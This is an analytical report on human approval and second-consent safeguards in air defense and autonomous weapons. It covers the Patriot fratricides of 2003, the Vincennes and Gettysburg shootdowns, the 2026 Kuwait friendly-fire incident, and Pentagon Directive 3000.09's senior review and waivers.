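After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required crews to get its specific permission for each engagement. This was a true second consent, since it came from a different organization with a wider view of the airspace, and the default was refusal.

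Requiring crews to get Air Force permission before firing also made Patriot nearly useless against the ballistic missiles it was deployed to stop. A ballistic missile fired from 150 kilometers away is in the air for about three minutes, ignoring air resistance. In that time the radar has to detect the missile, the crew has to request permission, and the Air Force has to reply early enough for an interceptor to reach it. Hawley says that ballistic missile attacks often leave too little time for this, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The crews launched nothing more during the war, and by luck no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

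Holding fire risks somewhat less damage than the number of incoming missiles suggests, because some of them will land where they do no harm. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots in Iraq destroyed nine ballistic missiles and did not engage another six because of where they were expected to land. But the computer can work out where a missile will land without a distant approver.

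Other changes reduced readiness less. The Army added oversight to the chain of command and now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. Hawley welcomed this but said training had not become much longer and soldiers still left crew jobs too soon. In tests of new Patriot software, mistakes like those of 2003 still happened, particularly when events departed from the script.

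The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board's task force wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, a repair of Mode 4, and changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control. These measures give the first decision-maker better information without adding delay at the moment of firing. They could have saved the Tornado without requiring anyone else to approve the shot. Safe corridors might have done less for White if the computer did report a missile that did not exist.

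The task force wanted to keep automation, and so does Hawley, because people approving every shot could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. The Pentagon accepts this argument too. Its current policy exempts supervised defensive systems of this kind from the extra senior approvals it requires for some other autonomous weapons. Hawley objects that crews in 2003 used a setting designed for saturation attacks in a war that had none.

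### Kuwait, March 2026

Air defenses shot down friendly aircraft again at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command confirmed in a press release, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. The shootdowns happened just after 7 a.m. local time on March 2, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

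Central Command said the cause was under investigation, and no official explanation seems to have appeared since. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, updated after September, still lists the three aircraft only as friendly-fire losses. It is therefore too early to call this another failure of automation, and it may not have involved a missile battery on the ground. The Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *من سماء الكويت إلى عمق إيران* relayed a CBS News report in which unnamed sources said a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot the F-15Es down. If they are right, a pilot made the mistake, and he or his controllers repeated it with the other two aircraft.

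The incident shows how much pressure there can be to fire. About 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Radar had not detected the drone, and the soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes before it hit. Nobody has shown that the attack made the Kuwaitis quicker to shoot. It also doesn't support looser firing rules, since nobody had seen a target to fire at.

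A second consent over Kuwait would probably have been useful only if it came from the Americans, who were best placed to know where their own fighters were. That would have been a dual key between allies, like the one for Britain's Thor missiles. But Thor took long enough to launch that there was time for a second key, while the Kuwaitis were defending their airspace during an attack and might have had only seconds to get an answer.

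## Human fire decisions on USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

Two American cruisers have shot down the wrong aircraft after people decided to fire, whereas the Patriot software of 2003 could launch a missile unless someone stopped it. On July 3, 1988, the captain of USS Vincennes fired at what he believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter and destroyed an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Several people took part in each decision, and some of them had information or authority that could have prevented the mistake.

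### Who can fire and who can stop a shot

Both ships use Aegis, a system of radars and computers that can track many aircraft and missiles at once. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes how the crew of Vincennes used it. Four large screens in the combat information center showed each aircraft or boat as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. An operator could attach a label such as "F-14" to a symbol. The screens could not show altitude as it changed, so an operator had to select the aircraft and read its altitude from a small text display on his console. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that.

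Only the captain and the tactical action officer, a senior officer on watch, could authorize a missile launch. The captain had a firing key, and leaving it unturned seems to have kept the missiles on their launchers. The launch on July 3 took three people:

1. The captain turned the key.
2. Three seconds later, the anti-air warfare coordinator, an officer at one of the air defense consoles, pressed the button for the missile.
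3. The missile system supervisor assigned a guidance radar, asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and pressed "firing authorize" 14 seconds after the captain turned the key. The first missile left three seconds later.

The supervisor was confirming the order and had no duty to check the target, although the procedure looks like the one in a nuclear launch center. The computer had already rejected his requests for a guidance radar more than 20 times because the coordinator had not completed a required step. That interlock checked whether people had pressed the right buttons, but not whether the aircraft was hostile.

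Officers outside the ship could also intervene. The captain of Vincennes reported to a task force commander on a flagship in Bahrain, although the rules let a captain act alone if he had no time to ask. In a carrier strike group, subordinates act on their own authority unless the admiral objects, an arrangement called "command by negation".

### Iran Air 655

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. On the morning of July 3, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were firing at Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport. Missiles from Vincennes hit the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff.

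The crew had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". When the track appeared, the identification supervisor checked a list of commercial flights. About three minutes after the airliner took off, he reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the supervisor had left his IFF equipment set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Word of an F-14 spread over the ship's internal circuits, and another sailor labeled the track an F-14 on the large screen.

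The ship's own recordings contradicted much of what the crew believed.

| | What the ship's computers recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Only a code in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | A military Mode II code linked to F-14s |
| Altitude near the end | Climbing through 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and increasing |
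| Course | Steady, inside the 20-mile-wide airway | Veering toward the ships |

When the airliner was 12 to 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer who coordinated information about air tracks began reporting that it was descending. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed this on as fact without checking his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. Three other sailors also believed the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

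The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. During that time he was also fighting the gunboats with one of his two main guns out of action, and sharp turns were throwing books and equipment onto the floor. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

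Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers. Reviewers disagreed about the importance of the false report that the aircraft was descending. Crist said it may have been "pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist's view seems more persuasive because Rogers was still weighing evidence. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because he had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. A report that it was climbing might have made him wait longer.

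### What the other participants knew

Rogers got a second person's consent to fire. When the airliner was about 28 miles away, his air warfare adviser told the task force by radio that the ship intended to fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The task force commander agreed within about a minute, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. His staff had no time to verify the identification and were poorly equipped to do so. Vincennes was automatically transmitting the airliner's correct, rising altitude to other ships, but the flagship's receiver for that data was not working. The airline schedules were in another office on the flagship.

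The false information kept moving up the chain of command after the shot. Crowe at first told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A more senior approver would probably have made the same mistake as the task force commander, since that approver would also have relied on the ship's reports.

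One officer on Vincennes came close to stopping the shot when he jumped up and told Rogers that the track was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The U.S. Department of Defense report does not record anyone checking the airliner's identity in response.

The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and correctly decided that it was no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his sailors said that they had recognized a regular airline flight and told their watch officer, who did not remember hearing it. The investigation's timeline lists no message passing any of this to Rogers, who had taken tactical command of Sides about three minutes before he fired. The captain of Sides may not have known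 that Rogers disagreed with him until it was too late to say so.

### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

Gettysburg directed air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. On the night of December 21, 2024, the carrier launched strikes against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, who answered with drones and cruise missiles. Early the next morning, local time, the cruiser fired one missile at each of two F/A-18Fs approaching the carrier to land. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

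Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not taken part in planning the strikes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on a series of equipment failures. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch did not know it. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too. The crew thought that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook the first one for a cruise missile.

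A missing IFF reply is strong evidence that a track is hostile only when the equipment works. If 98% of friendly aircraft normally reply and enemy missiles never do, silence multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 50. If faults block half of the friendly replies, silence only about doubles those odds, and a crew that does not know about the faults will be far too confident that the track is hostile. Vincennes had a similar problem interpreting the lack of a reply to its nine radio warnings. Five went out on a military frequency that airliners did not normally answer, and the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

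The public account of disagreement on Gettysburg is incomplete because the Navy blacked out names and many conclusions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that sailors did not press their doubts hard enough.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, citing unnamed sources while the investigation was still under way. He says that one operator received a valid encrypted reply from the jet, but that the crew misidentified it when the radar picked it up again after the helicopter landed. By his account, another operator recognized the jet's radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but a software fault delayed the report. He also says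 that someone on the carrier identified the jet as friendly on the air defense circuit but did not repeat it forcefully enough. The Navy has confirmed software faults affecting IFF across its Aegis ships, which supports part of Eyer's account, but the investigation's published findings don't settle the rest.

The carrier's staff had the authority to stop Gettysburg. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a military lawyer on the staff saw friendly markings on what the group had been treating as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the staff's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the cruiser by 11:26, so a faster order could have helped the second jet only if it had come almost immediately. The delay left other aircraft, including the third jet, at risk for longer. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire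 went unheard or ignored.

The Gettysburg investigators called the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. The 1988 reviewers of the Vincennes case were more lenient. They judged Rogers mainly by what his crew told him and found no negligence, and the defense secretary ordered that an administrative censure of one person involved be withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Rogers would probably have fared worse by the 2025 standard, since consoles a few feet away showed the correct altitude.

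On both ships, the burden of proof fell on anyone who doubted the target. The Vincennes crew assumed that an aircraft from Iran was hostile, and Eyer says that Gettysburg's orders during an attack were to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly. Silence therefore looked like agreement, although many of those who said nothing had only heard the same report. Extra approvers add almost no protection when they share an error in this way.

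### The case for one captain

The main argument for leaving the decision with the captain is that there is little time to make it. A cruise missile flying at 540 knots covers nine nautical miles a minute. If radar first detects it 18 nautical miles away, the crew has two minutes to identify it, fire and perhaps fire again. Crowe worried about the Silkworm, an Iranian shore-based missile which he said had a flight time of seconds. He argued that a captain cannot resolve every ambiguity before acting and "must be given some latitude".

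Earlier attacks gave the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg reason to fire quickly. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark in May 1987, the Navy told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and Gettysburg's crew faced real threats on the night it fired at returning American jets. A rule that delayed every defensive shot would have slowed the response to those threats as well as the shots at the jets.

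The other difficulty is that communications can fail. If Gettysburg had needed consent over Link 16 to fire, it could not have defended the carrier during the three hours the network was down.

These are good reasons not to require outside approval for every shot, but they don't show that the Vincennes crew had no time for a check. The task force answered quickly, and Rogers then waited more than two minutes before turning the key. The crew spent that time on warnings, the gunboats and the steps for launching a missile, and nobody checked the one number that might have changed Rogers's mind.

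### What a right to refuse would need

Comparing two altitude readings taken ten seconds apart could have been a simple, useful check on Vincennes. The airliner climbed more than 1,000 feet in roughly the last 40 seconds before Rogers turned the key, so the readings would have shown a gain of about 300 feet. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would help the captain and let anyone else in the room challenge a false report.

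Stronger evidence would have come from a source the air defense team did not control. The airliner's pilot was making a routine position report to Bandar Abbas at about the time Rogers fired. American ships in the Gulf each had one radio for civilian aviation frequencies, set to the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour. An officer with a second radio might have heard the pilot. Even hearing him would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed civilian routes and used civilian codes.

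The objection also has to have a definite effect. "Possible COMAIR" was only advice, which Rogers could acknowledge and set aside. An effective rule would let a designated officer stop the launch until someone had checked the disputed fact, for perhaps 20 seconds at most. A 540-knot missile would come three miles closer in that time. That delay might be acceptable at 18 miles but not at five, so the officer's power to stop the launch should end at a fixed distance, after which the captain could fire alone. Any mistaken objection before then would help a real attacker.

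For Gettysburg, the right to object would belong with officers on the carrier, who knew which jets were coming in to land. They already had the authority to stop the shot under command by negation but needed a reliable way to use it, such as a voice circuit reserved for cease-fire calls that the cruiser had to acknowledge. Location alone would not have been enough reason to object, because a missile aimed at the carrier also flies toward it.

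Whoever holds the right must also know which equipment is failing. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the Gettysburg investigation, admitted he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged a "questioning attitude". An officer who believed the IFF system was working would have had little reason to question a track that did not reply.

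## Senior review under Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 requires several senior Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. In this "senior review," the officials judge the weapon itself, long before it has a target. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version, which took effect on January 25, 2023. The directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

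### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's main standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Just Security reports that American diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague.

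The directive does not require a human in the loop or ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service explains that the human judgment it calls for means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who understands how a drone recognizes tanks and sends it to search one valley for one hour could probably meet the standard even if nobody is watching when it fires.

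The 2023 version also dropped the word "human" from phrases such as "human operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so software does not qualify.

Other requirements apply to every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unanticipated behavior. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs by itself. If engineers change the weapon after its first operational tests, testers must check that its safety features still work.

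### Six approvals from four officials

Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists, and military staff advises them.

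The Department of Defense gives the reviewers a list of things to verify at each stage. The main ones are below.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that operators and commanders can exercise it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon should stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask | No separate check |
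| Risk to anything that is not a target | The design and planned use take it into account | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Correcting faults | No separate check | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Monitoring | No separate check | A system exists to spot changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

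For most weapons, formal development begins only after engineers have reviewed a preliminary design, so a service can do a good deal of research before it needs senior review. The definition of fielding is stricter and covers any operational use, including the use of a prototype in combat.

### The flowchart applied to an invented drone

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review. Suppose that the Army wants a drone, here called the Marten, that patrols a square ten kilometers on a side for up to 90 minutes and attacks any mobile rocket launcher that its software recognizes. The rules lead to these questions:

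1. Does the directive cover the Marten? Yes. It is armed, and it isn't a mine, a cyber weapon or a munition that an operator steers to its target.
2. Can it select and attack targets by itself in any intended mode? Yes. The commander picks the area but not the launchers, and "any launcher of this model" is a class of targets, not a specific group. Adding another mode in which an operator picks each launcher would not change the answer.
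3. Does its planned use fit an exemption? No. It hunts for targets instead of defending something, and its warhead is lethal.
4. Does an earlier approval cover it? No, because the design is new.
5. Is there an urgent military need? If not, the Marten needs all six approvals.

The Marten would need no senior review if the Army removed the autonomous mode and had an operator choose every launcher, or if the Army used it only to protect a base from incoming drones, with a soldier able to stop it. If the officials approved the Marten for hunting launchers in a desert and the Army then wanted it to hunt fuel trucks in towns, it would probably have to go through both reviews again.

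A new setting can affect the risk of wrongful attacks more than a new design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Marten mistakes one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a launcher. In the desert it passes five civilian vehicles per flight, so 1,000 flights would produce two or three wrongful attacks. Over a town it passes 200 per flight, so 1,000 flights would produce about 95 if it finds no real launcher first. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is no worse than one in 2,000 would take tests on about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. A major software change could mean starting the count again.

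The service that wants a weapon also makes the first decision about whether it needs senior review. It must submit any weapon that does, and acquisition rules are supposed to make it record its reasons when it decides that a weapon is exempt. The working group gives advice if asked, but the directive does not require anyone outside the service to confirm the decision. A service in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe its drone as semi-autonomous to avoid review. By contrast, a technician working on a nuclear warhead does not decide whether the two-person rule applies.

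### Exemptions for defense

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very large
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal and non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

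Supervised here means that a human is on the loop. The defensive exemptions exist because of speed, but they cover only attacks on equipment, so a sentry gun that chose people as targets would need all six approvals.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text was narrower, exempting the defense of bases and vehicles only if they had people in them. The 2023 version added drones and uncrewed vessels, without limiting their exemption to defense against fast or large attacks. It also allowed for networked defenses, where the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects.

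The 2023 revision removed a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be designed not to choose new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 exemption from senior review depends instead on whether the weapon has a mode "intended" to be autonomous. A drone intended to hunt on its own when jammed would still need senior review. It is less clear whether a drone needs review if it merely has that ability and its instructions tell operators not to use it. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without approval, but no technical control enforces this rule.

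The defensive exemption covers weapons like Patriot, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Senior review covers realistic testing, training and doctrine, so it might have caught some of what went wrong. British investigators blamed the computer's overly broad criteria for identifying enemy missiles and crews' lack of practice with false alarms. The testing requirements still apply to exempt weapons, but no senior official has to confirm that they were met. The best argument for the exemption is that a base is also in danger if it has to wait for missile defenses while officials review them.

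### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the three reviewers were to request the waiver, apparently together, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of the four reviewing officials can request a waiver, so one official's request and the deputy secretary's agreement can replace all six approvals. The 2023 version also dropped the exception that protected legal review from a waiver, but the services still have a separate duty to have lawyers review each weapon, so that review would probably still happen.

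*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the fiscal year 2026 defense act, requires the secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09. It does not give the committees a veto, and a weapon could be in combat for weeks before they learn of the waiver.

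### Comparison with a dual key

Senior review resembles a dual-key system in that any one of the three officials can block a weapon by withholding approval. However, the officials approve a type of weapon, and do so only twice. Approval of the Marten would cover every copy and every flight within the approved scope, and the directive sets no expiry date for it. By contrast, Britain's Thor missiles needed two governments to act for each launch.

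Nothing inside the weapon checks whether the officials approved it, either, so an unapproved drone would still work if a unit received one. The review requirement therefore depends on people obeying it, in a way that permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear warheads do not.

The reviewing officials are also less independent of each other than Britain and the United States were under their dual-key arrangement. Britain could not order an American officer to turn his key, but the under secretaries and the vice chairman all work under the same secretary of defense, who can pressure them. They will mostly read the same test reports. Their different jobs help somewhat, because an engineer and a policy official may worry about different things.

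Senior officials review a weapon long before anyone fires it, so the review delays when troops get the weapon but never makes them lose a chance to fire once it is in service. Senior review can stop a badly tested weapon or one that operators don't understand. It can't help with a bad order, and it can reduce the risk that an approved weapon misidentifies a target only by making the weapon more accurate beforehand.

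### What is known about its use

In 2019, about seven years after the directive was issued, Pentagon officials said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. No approval has been publicly reported since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security concluded in July that the military does not seem to authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapon at present, but noted that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

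The defense committees may know more, because a 2024 law requires the secretary to report to them annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The empty public record could mean that the review discourages risky weapons, or that the services keep their weapons inside the exemptions by having an operator approve targets for a drone that could choose its own. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius works this way. If the second explanation is right, the directive still keeps a person choosing targets, even though no review takes place. This lasts only as long as the services think the operator is worth keeping, and jamming makes it harder to keep one. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

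Commercial AI models do not seem to have changed senior review yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or any other leading model in autonomous weapons.

### The watchdog's survey of ten projects

On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a rare report on how the Pentagon builds AI tools and weapons. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of more than 300 projects. Some projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

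The survey covered the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which come from a 2021 memo, not senior review. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment.

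The answers about monitoring are the most relevant to the directive, because the officials who approve fielding must verify that a monitoring system is in place. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the other 300, and some were at an early stage, when it is understandable not to know. But reviewers can verify a monitoring system only if the project team can show them one.

Staffing looks like the more serious problem. The office that helps teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those jobs by February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's work, told KJZZ that the tenets were only a memo, not a formal instruction. Directive 3000.09 has more force, since it requires weapons with AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed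 with the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and spell out the responsible office's duties.

### Pressure on people who refuse

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 28, 2026, keeps the approval step but makes it harder to reject a request. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that approvers must treat any delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Under the corrected version, dated November 5, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026).

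Other provisions shorten the reviews. Lawyers should generally finish within ten days of getting the information they need. A service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers are to give interim approval while the paperwork continues.

The memo does not change the rules on operational use, and accounts of it do not mention Directive 3000.09. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway because they are supervised defensive systems that target equipment. The memo's direct effect on senior review is therefore probably small. It matters because officials who review autonomous weapons could easily come under the same pressure.

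Much of the memo is sensible. Repeating an identical safety test wastes months, and drones are killing soldiers, as the attack at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait showed. A written reason can also strengthen a good refusal, because it tells the requester what to fix. But the burden is one-sided. An approver who refuses must sign a statement that goes to a task force whose job is to speed things up. The published accounts describe no equivalent requirement for someone who approves a system that later hits the wrong aircraft.

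Pressure of this kind has a larger effect when several people must agree. With the earlier error rates of 5%, three independent approvers together accept 0.0125% of bad weapons and refuse 14.3% of good ones. If fear of blame for delay makes each of them accept 10% of bad weapons and refuse only 2.5% of good ones, the share of good weapons they refuse together falls by about half, to 7.3%, but the share of bad weapons they accept rises eightfold, to 0.1%. That 0.1% is still small, but it assumes that the approvers err independently, and a memo from their boss affects all of them at once.

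### The revision that President Trump ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90-day deadline was September 3. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

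The Pentagon more likely missed its deadline than finished a revision without releasing it, though nobody has said so officially. An unreleased revision would be unusual, since the Pentagon published both earlier versions. A 2023 law also requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.

The order was meant to speed up deployment, and the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, quotes the memorandum as calling for the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The main question for whoever drafts the revision is therefore whether senior review is an unnecessary barrier. If no weapon has ever gone through the review, it can't have directly delayed many, though it may have discouraged the services from proposing some.

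In his letter, Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon against cutting testing time or safeguards, or limiting commanders' ability to use their judgment. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from deliberately tricking autonomous weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians, and whether they might do so to turn allied countries against American bases. Debates about approval rarely address this danger. The 2023 directive partly addresses it by requiring tests against enemy decoys and other countermeasures. A faster schedule would put those tests at risk, since it takes time to work out what an enemy might try.

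By contrast, a Senate bill from June would put design and safety requirements for such weapons into law (U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026)).

### Arguments about the standard and the definitions

Defenders of the directive consider its flexibility a strength because a missile defense system and a drone over a city need different kinds of human involvement. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version, an official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Department leaders thought the 2012 original was still fundamentally sound. The US government also argued in a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons that automated targeting can be more accurate and do less harm to civilians.

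Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want a binding treaty instead. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, citing accountability and the risk that machines will fail to tell civilians from combatants. Their argument that the present safeguard is fragile is strong, because the Pentagon wrote the standard, decides whether it has met it, can waive the review and can rewrite the directive. Their case is weaker if the alternative to an autonomous weapon is a less accurate one, but the directive does not require reviewers to show that the alternative would be less accurate.

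The standard is vague, and if nobody can say what level of judgment is appropriate, reviewers can always find grounds to refuse a weapon they doubt or to approve one under pressure. A more useful rule might require the service to write down, for each weapon, which decisions a person makes and what that person will know at the time. For the Marten, the service would write that a person chooses the area and hours after seeing a recent count of civilian traffic.

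Just Security makes a narrower complaint, arguing that the categories need an update rather than an overhaul, partly because the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous depends on how people use a weapon. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible autonomous use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, in Libya. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its strikes. The drone could fall into either category depending on how its operators used it.

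The directive applies to weapon systems, but AI is increasingly used for the decisions around them. Scale AI, an American company, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps of an operation and offer commanders courses of action. It is unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories. A missile that hits the building its operator selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if software suggested the building and the operator merely agreed.

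The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". If the extension also required senior review, it could overwhelm the reviewers. If even 30 of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects needed both reviews, four officials would have to give a total of 180 approvals on top of their other work.

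## Human approval of targets proposed by software

The Pentagon's senior review covers a whole type of weapon, but in an air campaign people mostly approve attacks on particular targets. Software increasingly finds those targets before a person approves the attack. Requiring that approval is a much weaker safeguard if the person has only seconds to decide or sees only what the software shows.

### From detection to strike

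Deliberate targeting means choosing targets in advance, usually buildings and other fixed sites. Dynamic targeting means attacking targets that appear during operations, such as a truck carrying a missile. Both follow roughly the same steps, and the US military now runs many of them through the Maven Smart System, a targeting program built mainly by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a case study of the Army corps that helped develop the system, describe how it works.

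1. **Detection.** Software marks possible targets in satellite or drone imagery, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label.
2. **Nomination.** An analyst proposes the object as a target, giving its location and the reasons for thinking it is military.
3. **Checks.** Military lawyers advise on whether the attack would be lawful, and other staff estimate the likely harm to civilians, known as collateral damage.
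4. **Approval.** A commander with the necessary authority says yes or no.
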